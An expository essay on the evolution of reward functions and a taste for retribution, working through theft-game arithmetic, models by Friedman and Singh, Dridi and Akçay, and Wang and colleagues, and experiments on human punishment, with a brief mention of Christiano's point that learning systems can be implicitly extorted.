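Evolution could also make a victim persistent by giving it an optimistic belief. Suppose the victim has no taste for retribution but begins life with an estimate of 5 for punishing. Every punishment still brings −1, so the estimate falls towards −1, but it turns negative only after the 18th punishment. The victim therefore outlasts the thief that gives up after ten.

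Experience gradually erases a belief because each new result replaces part of the old estimate, but it keeps confirming a taste, because the taste is part of every new result. The effect of potential-based shaping fades with experience in the same way as a belief, but a taste for retribution adds reward at every punishment and never subtracts any later.

The table shows what four victims lose over 100 rounds against thieves of different persistence.

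| Victim | Punishments before it stops | Thief gives up after 10 | Thief gives up after 25 | Thief never gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5 | 205 | 205 | 205 |
| Weak taste, worth 0.5 | 8 | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| Optimistic belief, starting at 5 | 18 | 30 | 218 | 218 |
| Strong taste, worth 1.5 | Never stops | 30 | 75 | 300 |

Against the first thief, the belief works as well as the strong taste, and against the thief that never gives up, the victim loses much less with the belief. If all thieves gave up quickly, selection would not favor the taste over the belief. But if the belief lasts for 18 punishments, a thief benefits from being willing to endure 19. It loses 18 in those rounds and then gains 2 in each of the other 82, for a total of 146. Thieves should therefore evolve more persistence, and victims would need ever more optimistic beliefs to keep up, whereas no thief can outlast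 a taste that exceeds the loss from punishing.

If a victim has a single estimate of the value of punishing thieves in general, one stubborn thief can also lower that estimate so far that the victim gives in to every later thief.

The weak taste leads the victim to punish three more times, which lowers its fitness, without deterring either of the thieves in the table that could be deterred. Unlike a rival firm, a thief can't adjust its behaviour slightly, so a small bias may not affect what it does. That makes it harder to see how a strong taste could evolve in small steps, but variation among thieves would help. If some thieves give up after six or seven punishments, the weak taste is enough to deter them, and a slightly stronger taste deters a few more.

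### Each side gains if the other one adapts

According to Morris and colleagues, flexibility lets both players treat different opponents differently, but in a competitive game it can also lead to systematically bad results.

The thief benefits from learning. Suppose half of the victims it meets always punish and half never do. A thief that always steals gets −100 from the first kind and 200 from the second, an average of 50. A thief that learns gets −10 and 200, an average of 95.

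A victim would do best to punish thieves that can learn and put up with those that can't. But until the tenth theft is over, a thief that will give up after ten thefts looks exactly like one that will never give up, so the victim has to commit to a response before it knows which kind it faces. With the numbers above, always punishing beats giving in early, as the unbiased victim does, if more than about 35% of thieves are the kind that give up.

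The next table gives both players' totals when each either learns as described above or never changes its behaviour. The thief's total comes first.

| | Victim that learns | Victim that always punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thief that learns | 185, −205 | −10, −30 |
| Thief that always steals | 185, −205 | −100, −300 |

A thief facing a resolute victim should learn, because it then loses 10 instead of 100. A victim facing a thief that always steals should also learn, because it then loses 205 instead of 300. Each player therefore does best when it is stubborn and its opponent adapts. If both are stubborn, both do very badly.

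Morris and colleagues identify two possible outcomes for evolution. In the familiar one, victims punish resolutely and thieves learn whom they can safely rob. In the inverted one, thieves steal regardless of punishment, so victims learn not to punish. The inverted outcome is coherent, though it sounds odd, because a victim who retaliated against such thieves would only waste effort.

### The side that gives way first evolves to be rigid

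Which outcome evolves depends on what happens when two flexible learners meet. According to Morris and colleagues, the role that backs down first evolves rigidity, and the table shows why.

In a population where everyone learns, the victims back down first and lose 205. A mutant victim that always punishes loses only 30, because the thieves it meets can still learn to stop stealing. Selection therefore strongly favours rigid victims. A mutant thief that always steals gets 185, the same as the other thieves, because the victims surrender to both. Once rigid victims are common, it does far worse than a thief that learns. The population therefore ends up at the familiar outcome, with victims that always punish and thieves that learn.

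The opposite happens if punishment takes 10 from the thief instead of 3. A punished theft now brings the thief −8, so the thief's estimate of the value of stealing turns negative after two punished thefts, while the victim is still willing to punish. When both are learners, the thief loses 16 and the victim loses 6 before the theft stops.

A victim in this population gains nothing from a taste for retribution, because its ordinary learning lasts long enough. A thief, however, would gain a great deal from being stubborn. If it kept stealing, it would lose 8 on each of the first five thefts, the victim would then surrender, and 95 unpunished thefts would bring the thief's total to 150. A liking for theft worth more than 8 would make it keep stealing. So in a population of learners, harsher punishment can favour stubborn thieves instead of resolute victims.

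The starting point also matters, because stubborn thieves can't invade when resolute victims are already common. Each thief would lose 800. But when thieves give up that quickly, a victim that could be worn down loses the same 6 as a resolute one, so such victims can become more common by chance. Stubborn theft becomes advantageous once more than about 83% of victims can be worn down.

### What makes one side give way

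Two features of the game push the victim towards surrender. Punishing always brings the victim an immediate loss, whatever the thief does, while stealing brings the thief an immediate gain whenever the victim lets it pass. If the players learn mostly from immediate results, those results will therefore reinforce stealing more often than punishing.

The second is that the victim's reward for persistence is an absence of thefts. The victim has to connect that absence with a fight many rounds earlier, while the thief only has to connect a theft with the blow that follows it. A taste for retribution makes the useful act immediately rewarding, as the thirst penalty does in the Hungry-Thirsty world.

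The outcome also depends on whether the thief keeps experimenting. The thief that loses 8 from each punished theft gives up after two, but it might still try again about once in ten rounds. Each time the victim punishes a new attempt, it loses 1 and its estimate of the value of punishing falls a little further. After three more attempts it stops punishing. The thief then needs about eight successful thefts before its estimate of the value of stealing is positive again, and after that it steals every time. All of this takes around 110 rounds, so the victim's flexibility is good enough in a relationship of 100 rounds but disastrous in one of 1,000.

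The prediction that victims will be resolute therefore depends on the costs, the number of meetings, how often each side experiments and how far ahead each can learn to look. MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation shows that one plausible kind of learner ends up with resolute punishment, but not that evolution favours retribution wherever there are thieves.

The victim's bias has two separate effects. It corrects the victim's short-sightedness, as the thirst penalty did for a single agent. It also changes the thief's behaviour, which no reward could do in a world without other learners. If the victim had perfect foresight and knew the thief would give up after ten thefts, it would punish without any taste for punishment, so the correction would be unnecessary. But if the thief had perfect foresight too, the bias's effect on the thief would still matter.

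### Anger as a guarantee

Suppose both players reason perfectly, know each other's preferences and know that the game has 100 rounds. In the last round, an unbiased victim has no future thefts to prevent, so it won't give up 1 to punish, and the thief steals. In round 99, both players know what will happen in round 100 and that punishing can't change it, so the victim again does nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the thief steals 100 times without punishment and the victim loses 200.

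A victim with a known taste for retribution worth 1.5 would punish even in round 100, because it would enjoy doing so. The thief would lose 1 from each theft, so it would never steal, and the victim would lose nothing and never have to punish.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this kind of argument in 1987, describing emotions as guarantors of threats and promises. Robert Frank developed it in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. On this view, people who lose their temper are hard to exploit because others can see that they will retaliate without weighing the consequences. Their rage looks irrational once the harm is done, but people known to be prone to it suffer less harm.

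The weakness of the argument is its assumption that the victim's taste for retribution is known. The forum essay *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* raises the problem that bluffers who faked the signs of such emotions could have out-competed people who really had them. Firms with a known bonus faced the same problem.

In the theft game, suppose thieves avoid angry-looking victims but test each one once in 100 rounds. A victim with a real taste for retribution punishes the test and loses 3. A mimic looks just as angry but does nothing, so it loses only 2, and mimics become more common. If thieves meet each victim only once, the expected gain from robbing an angry-looking victim is 2 − 3q, where q is the share of such victims that really punish. Robbing them therefore becomes profitable when more than a third are mimics, and the angry look no longer protects anyone.

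Learning from repeated encounters avoids much of this trouble. The thieves in the simulated game respond to the punishments they receive, so they don't need to read faces. A mimic that wants to deter such a thief has to punish it ten times, and by then it has lost as much as a victim with a real taste for retribution. The argument for such a taste is therefore much stronger among neighbours who meet repeatedly than among strangers.

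### Revenge on strangers

Friedman and Singh study the harder case in *Evolution and Negative Reciprocity*. Their players face a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

A cheated player can then take revenge. Inflicting a loss of h on the culprit lowers the avenger's fitness by ch, where c is between 0 and 1, and gives the avenger a pleasure of v ln h, which doesn't add to its fitness. The avenger chooses h to maximise v ln h − ch. The derivative, v/h − c, is zero at h = v/c, so the avenger loses v and the culprit loses v/c. The parameter v is therefore the amount of fitness an individual is willing to give up for revenge.

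If v is greater than c, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, since 2 − v/c is less than 1. For example, if c is 0.5 and v is 1, a culprit gains 2 and loses 2, ending with 0, while cooperating would have given it 1. Cooperation can sustain itself once more than two thirds of the players cooperate. Below that share, too many cooperators are cheated and lose payoff by taking revenge, and the population moves towards universal defection.

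So vengeance is good for the population. The trouble is that it is bad for the avenger. If a share s of the players cooperate, a cooperator's expected fitness is

2s − 1 − v(1 − s),

which falls as v rises unless there are no culprits at all. With 95% cooperators, a player with v = 1 has a fitness of 0.85, and a player with no taste for vengeance has 0.90. The second player enjoys the same deterrence without contributing to it. Selection drives v down, and once it drops below 0.5, defection pays again even when everybody else cooperates.

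In the theft game, the victim meets the same thief 100 times, so it keeps the whole benefit of reforming the thief. But when a player punishes a stranger, the benefit goes to other people, whom the player may never meet.

Friedman and Singh reject two easy solutions. The first is that relatives could share the benefit, as they do in ant colonies, but Friedman and Singh put relatedness in typical human groups at only about 0.05. The second, proposed by Frank, is that visible anger could deter culprits from attacking the individual who shows it, but mimics would fake it.

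### Norms that make revenge worthwhile

Their own solution relies on groups with reputations. Members cooperate with each other and meet culprits only outside the group. The more vengeful a group is on average, the fewer outsiders dare to cheat its members. The group also has a norm for how much a cheated member should spend on revenge. A member that falls short by x loses status worth x²/(2a) in fitness, where a is the group's tolerance.

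Suppose the norm is 4 and a is 1. When someone cheats a member, its costs depend on how it responds:

- if it does nothing, it saves the cost of revenge but loses 4²/2 = 8 in status;
- if it meets the norm in full, it pays 4;
- if it spends 3, it pays 3 plus ½ in status, or 3.5 in all.

The last choice involves the smallest loss. In general, the best response is to fall short of the norm by exactly *a*. People in such a group should talk as if they were more vengeful than they are. The sanction doesn't reduce the group's total status, because in the model the status that one member loses goes to the others.

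Friedman and Singh then argue that groups with better norms will do better, until actual revenge reaches the level that is best for the group, which balances the fitness lost in each act of revenge against the number of culprits the group's reputation keeps away. They assume that the frequency of culprits is e^(−v/b), where v is now the group's average level of revenge and b is the hostility of the environment, and they conclude that the best level is b − 2. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, which make average fitness 1 − (2 + v)e^(−v/b), and that is lowest when v is b − 2. With b at 5, fitness is −1 without revenge, about −1.7 at the supposed best level of 3, and about 0.6 at a level of 20.

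The general idea holds under other assumptions. Suppose some culprits attack however fierce a group's reputation is. With no vengeance, half of a member's encounters are with culprits. This share falls to 12% at a vengeance level of 3, but only a little further, to 10%, at a level of 6. Average fitness is 0 with no vengeance, 0.4 at level 3 and 0.2 at level 6, so moderate vengeance is best. Whether real groups face this kind of trade-off is an empirical question.

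In this account, genes set only a person's capacity for vengeance, and experience within the group determines how much vengeance the person shows. Friedman and Singh mention media stories about children from Belfast and Lebanon who spent summers in the United States. The children reportedly adapted to the milder norm there within a few months and adapted back when they went home. These are anecdotes, but they fit badly with a taste that experience cannot alter. A fixed taste could still produce different behaviour, though, if the consequences of acting on it differ from place to place.

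The model also assumes that norms which spread are good for the people who hold them. Friedman and Singh consider this reasonable for norms that parents pass to their children, but concede that it may fail for norms that teenagers pick up from one another. A feud that kills half the young men of two villages could persist because teenagers learn the norm from one another, even though it serves nobody's fitness.

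### Punishers in small groups

A taste for punishing can also survive without status or visible anger. Herold's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model*, which extends his models of people who return favours, shows that this can happen when groups form at random, players meet anonymously within them and nobody can observe anyone's preferences. But unlike people who return favours, punishers either take over the whole population or disappear from it.

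The theft game helps explain this. Suppose a thief picks victims at random from a group of ten and knows how many of them punish, but not which ones. The thief gains by stealing if fewer than two thirds of them punish, so protecting the group takes seven punishers. If fewer than six of the others punish, a punisher loses an extra 1 for every theft it suffers and doesn't deter the thief. If exactly six others punish, it ends theft for the whole group. If seven or more others punish, nobody steals and the punisher loses nothing by having a taste for retribution.

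When punishers are rare, hardly any group has six of them, so the taste for retribution only lowers fitness and dies out. But the taste barely lowers fitness when punishers are common, and it occasionally decides the outcome.

This result offers a way around the free-rider problem in Friedman and Singh's model, where no single player makes a noticeable difference. It does not explain how punishers first became common. The taste that evolves between two players who meet repeatedly could help explain this, because it is advantageous even when only one individual has it.

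### Learners that others can train

By stealing regardless of the consequences, a stubborn thief in effect trains the unbiased victim to stop resisting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a similar weakness in AI systems in his 2018 essay "Implicit extortion". An extortionist can harm a learning system whenever the system does something the extortionist dislikes, without announcing a threat. A system that learns from reward will come to comply, perhaps without representing the situation as extortion.

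Suppose an extortionist takes 3 from an agent each time it refuses to hand over 2. The agent learns to hand over the 2 because that loses less. A built-in reward of more than 1 for refusing would make it refuse every time, just as a taste for retribution keeps the victim of theft punishing when the reward exceeds what the victim loses by punishing. If the extortionist loses something by carrying out the threat and can learn, it will eventually stop.

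One reply to Christiano's argument is that people also learn from reward, yet they often resist threats even when resisting does them great harm. This may be because evolution built something like vindictiveness into their reward function. A designer could in principle do the same for a machine. But like the victim, the machine would then lose 3 instead of 2 in every round against an extortionist that never gives up.

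## Learning to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two animals both gain if they groom each other, but in any single round each does better by accepting grooming and giving none. Dridi and Akçay modelled pairs like this to find out whether animals would evolve to find cooperation rewarding in itself. The learners in their model evolved rewards that differ from their payoffs, though part of the difference may come from how these particular learners learn.

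### Four inherited rewards

The model pairs individuals at random from a large population, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma for many rounds. As before, b is the benefit of helping and c is the cost. Each round, a player gets b − c if both cooperate, −c if only it cooperates, b if only its partner cooperates, and 0 if both defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0. A player's average payoff over the game determines how many offspring it has.

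Each player learns from four inherited numbers rather than from these payoffs. The numbers are u(C,C), u(C,D), u(D,C) and u(D,D), one for each outcome of a round. The first letter is the player's own action and the second is its partner's, with C for cooperate and D for defect. Dridi and Akçay call these numbers utilities, and together they make up the player's reward function. If the default held, the utilities would equal the payoffs.

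A player keeps a value V for each action. When it takes action a and its partner takes action a′, it updates the value of a:

V(a) ← V(a) + αₜ u(a, a′)

The learning rate αₜ falls as the game goes on, so early rounds matter most. The value of the action it didn't take stays the same. In the next round, it cooperates with probability

P(C) = exp[λV(C)] / (exp[λV(C)] + exp[λV(D)])

where a larger λ makes it choose the action with the higher value more consistently.

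Here, any positive reward raises the value of an action, even if the reward is smaller than expected, whereas in Q-learning a smaller-than-expected reward lowers the estimate. Any negative reward lowers the action's value.

### Why both players have to find an outcome rewarding

Suppose a pair cooperates in almost every round. Each round of mutual cooperation adds αₜ u(C,C) to each player's value for cooperating. If the reward u(C,C) is positive for both players, both become more likely to cooperate again. If it is negative for one of them, that player's value for cooperating falls until defecting looks better, and the cooperation ends.

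The same reasoning applies to the other three outcomes. Dridi and Akçay show that small departures from an outcome shrink if both players have a positive reward for it, and grow if either has a negative one. The condition depends only on the sign of the reward, not on how it compares with what the other action would have brought.

To see why, let p be a player's probability of cooperating, and let R_C and R_D be its average rewards when it cooperates and when it defects. On average, p changes in proportion to

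p(1 − p) × [p R_C − (1 − p) R_D]

A player reinforces an action only when it takes that action, so a common action with a modest reward can end up more strongly reinforced than a rare action with a larger one.

Suppose two players' rewards equal their payoffs, with b = 3 and c = 1. If both cooperate 90% of the time, cooperating brings an average reward of 1.7 and defecting brings 2.7. But they cooperate nine times as often as they defect, so cooperation brings more total reward per round (0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53) than defection (0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27) and becomes more frequent. If both cooperate only half the time, cooperation brings 0.25 per round and defection 0.75, so defection becomes more frequent.

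The tipping point for two such players is a two-thirds probability of cooperating. In general, it is 1/2 + c/(2b), so cooperation is easier to reach when c is small relative to b. Early luck can carry a pair past this point. If αₜ is 0.5 in the first round, λ is 2 and both players happen to cooperate, each player's probability of cooperating rises from 50% to 88%. If only one cooperates, its probability falls to 27% and its partner's falls to 5%. Two identical players can therefore settle on mutual cooperation in one game and on mutual defection in another.

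### Four types of learner

Because the signs matter so much, Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of player defined by the signs of their rewards.

| Type | Both cooperate | Only it cooperates | Only its partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | + | − | + | 0 |
| Other-regard | + | + | − | − |
| Manipulator | + | − | + | − |
| Selfish | − | − | + | + |

Realistic players have rewards with the same signs as the payoffs. They include players whose rewards equal the payoffs. Selfish players aren't payoff maximisers, despite the name. They find mutual cooperation unpleasant although it is good for their fitness.

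Realistic players can invade a Selfish population. In any game with a Selfish player, both players learn to defect and get 0. Two Realistic players sometimes learn to cooperate. If they do so in 40% of games, they average 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per round.

Whether a Realistic population resists invasion depends on b/c and on how often different pairs end up cooperating. For example, suppose Other-regard players reach mutual cooperation with Realistic ones in half their games, and in the other half they cooperate while the Realistic player defects. A rare Other-regard player then averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the Realistic majority averages 0.8. With these frequencies, Other-regard could invade only if b/c were above 6.

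If Realistic and Other-regard players instead reach mutual cooperation in 70% of their games with each other, a rare Other-regard player averages 1.1 and can invade. Without Manipulators, the population then settles at half Realistic and half Other-regard, with everyone averaging 1.55. A Selfish mutant would get only 1.5. But Other-regard can't persist without Realistic players, and each of the other three types can invade a population of only Other-regard players.

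Manipulators can also be stable. Against a constant defector, a Manipulator gets a negative reward whether it cooperates or defects, so it keeps switching between the two. If its reward is −4 when only it cooperates and −1 when both defect, it cooperates in a fifth of the rounds. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector then averages 0.6 per round, while two Manipulators that cooperate with each other get 2 each. A defector could invade only if Manipulators cooperated with it in more than two thirds of the rounds.

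The payoff-like reward is therefore stable in some conditions, mostly when b/c is low. When neither Realistic nor Manipulator is stable on its own, the population ends up as a mixture that always includes Realistic players. But the chance that a pair reaches cooperation is a free parameter in this analysis, because there is no general method for calculating it from the rewards.

### Letting all four rewards evolve

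Dridi and Akçay removed this limitation with simulations in which each reward could take any value from −10 to 10. Games lasted 150 rounds, and the population had 2,000 members, all with the same four rewards. The program repeatedly introduced a mutant and used population-genetic formulas to determine whether it took over. Grouping the sets of rewards by which of the four are positive and which are negative gives 16 classes, so the population would spend about 6% of the time in each class if all were equally successful.

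Six classes each took up more than 10% of the time. Two of them were Selfish and Manipulator, and the other four were:

- Avoid Sucker's Payoff, which is like Realistic but has a positive reward for mutual defection;
- Matcher, which has positive rewards only when both players do the same thing;
- Pareto, which has a positive reward only for mutual cooperation;
- Anti-Cooperation, which has positive rewards for everything except mutual cooperation.

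Avoid Sucker's Payoff did best when b/c was low. As b/c rose, Manipulator, Matcher and Pareto became able to invade it, and players cooperated more. Selfish accounted for about 15% to 20% of the time at every b/c and was the most common class when b/c was high. Anti-Cooperation also did well at high b/c because it can exploit some cooperative types, such as Pareto.

The table compares the payoffs with the evolved rewards. The ranges cover simulations from Dridi and Akçay's preprint with b/c at 2, 4, 6 and 8.

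| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Average reward | Share of time the reward was positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 to 7 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 56–59% |
| Only it cooperates | −1 | −4.8 to −3.0 | 11–28% |
| Only its partner cooperates | 2 to 8 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 60–63% |
| Both defect | 0 | 2.6 to 3.8 | 69–78% |

Mutual defection had the highest average reward, although its payoff ranks third. One sentence in the paper's discussion contradicts these averages by ranking defection against a cooperator first. The averages combine different populations from different times, so they may not describe any population that existed.

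The most consistent result is a dislike of cooperating with a defector. The reward for mutual cooperation was positive only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is fairly weak support for the idea that cooperation evolves to be rewarding in itself, although populations with such a reward became more successful as b/c rose.

Games of 50 rounds gave essentially the same results, but with 10 rounds Selfish was the most common class at every b/c. A Selfish player can learn only to defect, so it learns quickly. A player that can learn either to cooperate or to defect takes longer, and Selfish partners exploit it while it learns. As in the Hungry-Thirsty world, a short life favours a reward that speeds up learning.

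### Rewards that include the partner's payoff

In another set of simulations, Dridi and Akçay built regard for the partner directly into the reward. If a player gets payoff π and its partner gets π′, the player's reward is

u = π + m(π + c + k)(π′ + c + k) + aπ′ + d|π − π′|

where k is a constant, set to 2 in the main simulations. The player inherits m, a and d, each between −1 and 1. A positive a makes the partner's payoff rewarding, and a positive m makes it more rewarding when the player's own payoff is also high. A negative d makes unequal payoffs unpleasant.

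When b/c was low, m stayed near zero and a and d were negative on average, so players disliked both inequality and their partner's success. Above a certain b/c, the average m rose suddenly to about 0.5, while a and d moved closer to zero. Mutual cooperation then became the most rewarding outcome, and mutual defection became the least rewarding.

Surprisingly, pairs didn't reach mutual cooperation more often as a result. Mutual defection became rarer, but rounds in which only one player cooperated became more common. This happened because most populations now had positive rewards for all four outcomes, so a pair could settle on any of them, including one in which one player always helps and the other never does. For example, with b = 8, c = 1, m = 0.5 and the other two weights at zero, the rewards are 57 for mutual cooperation, 19 for defecting against a cooperator, 10 for cooperating with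 a defector and 4.5 for mutual defection.

The positive m is hard to interpret because the expression it multiplies is always positive, so raising m raises the reward for every outcome. When both players defect, their payoffs are zero and the other terms vanish, so m alone determines whether the reward for mutual defection is positive or negative. Selection for a higher m may therefore partly be selection for more positive rewards in general, rather than for concern about the partner.

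### Why the rewards differ from the payoffs

Dridi and Akçay conclude that selection need not lead to a correct representation of fitness effects in the brain. Reward functions that made both mutual cooperation and mutual defection pleasant did well, and the outcomes rank differently by average reward than by payoff. These results count against another possibility they considered, that the positive reward for mutual cooperation is simply accurate because mutual cooperation raises fitness.

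Their explanation is that the game is repeated, while the reward describes only a single round. Suppose two players have been cooperating with b = 3 and c = 1. Defecting once brings a player 3 instead of 2. If this tips the pair into mutual defection with 100 rounds left, the player gains 1 and then loses 200, but the reward for that round reflects only the gain.

This explanation is right but incomplete, because the mismatch requires both a repeated game and a learner that credits each action only with its immediate result. The payoffs of all the rounds add up to the player's fitness, so a learner that could connect later losses to the earlier defection would not need a different reward.

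### How much depends on the learning rule

A more unusual feature of the players' learning rule is that the zero point of reward matters. Suppose that every player with payoff-based rewards also finds 2 units of food per round, whatever it does. The rewards of 2, −1, 3 and 0 become 4, 1, 5 and 2. The differences in fitness between the actions stay the same, but a player that always cooperates with a defector now gets a reward of 1 instead of −1, so it can learn to let its partner exploit it indefinitely.

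If staying alive instead uses up 2.5 units per round, the rewards become −0.5, −3.5, 0.5 and −2.5. A player then likes only one outcome, defecting while its partner cooperates, and its partner dislikes that outcome, so no outcome is stable for the pair. Neither change would matter to a perfect maximiser, because all games last equally long.

The zero point also matters much less if the learner moves its estimates towards the rewards it receives, as a Q-learner does. Its estimate for each action settles near that action's average reward, so adding a constant to every reward raises both estimates equally. Apart from occasional exploration, mutual cooperation lasts for such a learner only if u(C,C) is greater than u(D,C), and mutual defection lasts if u(D,D) is greater than u(C,D).

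A learner of this kind with payoff-based rewards would defect, because defecting always brings c more than cooperating. The Q-learners in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* defected when their rewards were ordinary payoffs. This kind of learner would also defect with the average rewards that evolved in Dridi and Akçay's simulations, because at every b/c in the table the reward for defecting against a cooperator was higher than the reward for mutual cooperation. So the same inherited rewards can support cooperation under one learning rule and prevent it under another.

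The high reward for mutual defection is probably also due to the learning rule. In Dridi and Akçay's model, a positive reward for this outcome helps a player settle on defection when its partner defects. A Q-learner doesn't need this help, because its payoff of 0 for mutual defection is already better than the −1 it gets for cooperating with a defector.

However, a simple argument suggests that selection would still favour rewards that differ from payoffs in some way if the players were Q-learners. Suppose a mutant gets an extra reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, for a total of 5. It prefers to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than a third of the time, and to defect otherwise. Against a player that learns from payoffs alone, it ends up defecting and getting a payoff of 0, like everyone else. But two mutants that start out cooperating half the time will usually learn to cooperate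 and get a payoff of 2 per round. If the game is long enough for losses during learning to be negligible, the mutants can spread just as Realistic players spread among Selfish ones.

The claim that payoffs are not always the best reward in a repeated game seems fairly robust. The particular rewards that evolved are much less robust, and we can't apply them to real animals without knowing how those animals learn.

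### Groups of five that share a resource

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019; preprint 2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues let social rewards evolve in a richer setting. Their neural-network agents play two games on a grid for 1,000 steps at a time, in groups of five drawn from a population of 50.

In Cleanup, agents get 1 point per apple, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply. An agent has to leave the apples to clean the water, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once an area is empty. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to take 50 away from another.

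Each agent's reward is its own points plus the output of a small reward network. The network's inputs are the recent points of all five players, with older points counting for less (half as much after about 27 steps). The network's weights evolve, so agents can come to like or dislike other agents' success.

Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Reward network | How groups form | Result |
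|---|---|---|
| None | At random | Group total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators play with cooperators | No better than with random groups |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's points | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's points | Cooperators play with cooperators | Very high totals in both games |
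| One shared by the group, selected by the group's total | At random | About as high as with cooperators grouped together |

The level of selection can determine whether a reward for cooperating evolves. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gives up 2 apples to clean, and its work produces 5 extra apples that the group's five members share equally. The cleaner ends up 1 apple worse off, but the group's total rises by 3. Selection on the group's total therefore favours a reward that makes the agent clean, while selection on individual points disfavours it.

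Wang and colleagues also examined the best shared networks. In Cleanup, finding other agents' success rewarding seems to have been enough. In Harvest, the networks evolved two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex preference that helps prevent overharvesting.

When agents share a network, the group's total points determine whether the network spreads, so a reward for other agents' success isn't really a departure from fitness. The five agents resemble identical relatives in this respect, although their behaviour evolves separately and is selected on individual points. The arrangement with separate networks and random groups, where rewards mostly evolved to be selfish, is the better comparison with Dridi and Akçay.

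The difference is probably partly due to who benefits when another player learns to cooperate. Dridi and Akçay's players keep one partner for the whole game, so a player whose rewards lead its partner to cooperate gets the benefit itself. Wang and colleagues' agents learn over many episodes with changing partners, so most of that benefit goes to others. The studies also differ in group size, and Wang and colleagues' agents inherit copies of already trained networks, while Dridi and Akçay's learn from scratch. Wang and colleagues also let every agent see exactly how many points the others received, which real animals can rarely do.

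More recent papers, such as *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, design cooperative rewards instead of letting them evolve. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gives software agents a bonus meant to reward only cooperation by both sides, much like the mutant's extra reward above. Agents with the bonus reached the socially best equilibrium more often. Because the designers chose the bonus, this result doesn't test whether selection would favour it.

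## What people's punishing shows about an evolved taste for retribution

In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation, victims of theft evolved a reward for retaliating that they could not unlearn. People retaliate too, but that alone doesn't show they have inherited such a reward. Someone who cared only about their own payoff would also retaliate if they expected better treatment afterwards.

Stronger evidence would need to show that people punish even when doing so leaves them worse off and can't deter anyone. It would also need to include signs that the satisfaction is a primary reward, not a secondary one that people acquire because retaliation has usually benefited them. There is good evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

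### Punishment that the target never learns about

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let people punish in secret. In their game, a punisher and a bystander each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply whatever the trustee receives by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returns 0%, 25% or 50% of one player's share, and a computer decides what the other player gets back. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend any part of it to take twice that amount from the trustee.

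Suppose the multiplier is 4, so the punisher's 5 francs become 20, and the trustee returns none of it. If the punisher spends 2 francs to punish the trustee, the trustee loses 4 and the punisher gets nothing in return.

In the open version, the trustee learns about the punishment from a letter. In the hidden version, nobody tells him, and he can't work it out from his final payment because he doesn't know how much he started with. The punishers knew this and had to pass a quiz on it. They were 111 young men in Zurich, and each played 54 games with different partners.

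The men punished unfair trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. Unfairness increased the likelihood of punishing with an effect size of 0.61 for hidden punishment and 1.08 for open punishment (0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). The men also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, though less often. For those trustees, the effect of unfairness on the amount spent on hidden punishment narrowly missed statistical significance.

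Hidden punishment could also come from envy of a trustee who ends up with more money. To check this, Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer chose all the returns. The men punished less in these games than when a trustee had deliberately chosen the same return, so envy can't explain all of the hidden punishment.

This is good evidence that some people will pay to harm a wrongdoer even when they get nothing else for it. It is less clear how much they would pay, because Crockett and colleagues paid out only one of the 54 games, picked at random, so spending a whole franc in one game lowered a man's expected earnings by less than 2 centimes.

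The men rarely reported retributive motives, rating them 1.75 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Those who reported wanting to deter spent more on open than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42), but reported retributive motives were almost unrelated to hidden punishment (0.02). Surveys are therefore a poor guide to the underlying taste for retribution. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, presented about 900 people with a criminal case and concluded that retributive judgements are less widespread than some philosophers claim. Their result concerns what people endorse, and people may punish for reasons they don't endorse or recognise.

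### Revenge or dislike of falling behind

A cheat often ends up richer than the victim, so it is hard to tell whether the victim resents the loss itself or having less than the cheat. In 2012, Raihani and McAuliffe separated the two with a game in which one player starts with $0.70 and a partner can steal $0.20. Depending on the treatment, the theft left the victim with more than the thief, the same amount or less. The loss was the same each time, so a desire for revenge should have led to punishment in all three cases. But victims punished only when they ended up with less than the thief.

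Bone and Raihani (2015) repeated the experiment with changes in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*. They recruited 4,912 people in the United States. Half were potential victims, who started with $1.10. A victim could buy up to four units of punishment at 5 cents each. For some victims, each unit took 15 cents from the partner, which narrowed the gap between them by 10 cents. For the others, each unit took 5 cents, so punishing left the gap unchanged. The table shows how many players punished.

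| Situation | Partner loses 15 cents per unit | Partner loses 5 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Partner did not steal | 4% | 3% |
| Partner stole, but victim is not behind | 19% | 6% |
| Partner stole, and victim is behind | 34% | 10% |

In the first column, theft raised punishment by 15 percentage points even when it didn't leave the victim behind, and falling behind added another 15. When punishers were behind, they most often bought exactly enough punishment to make the payoffs equal. Those who weren't behind usually bought the maximum, which fits a wish to hurt the thief or to get further ahead.

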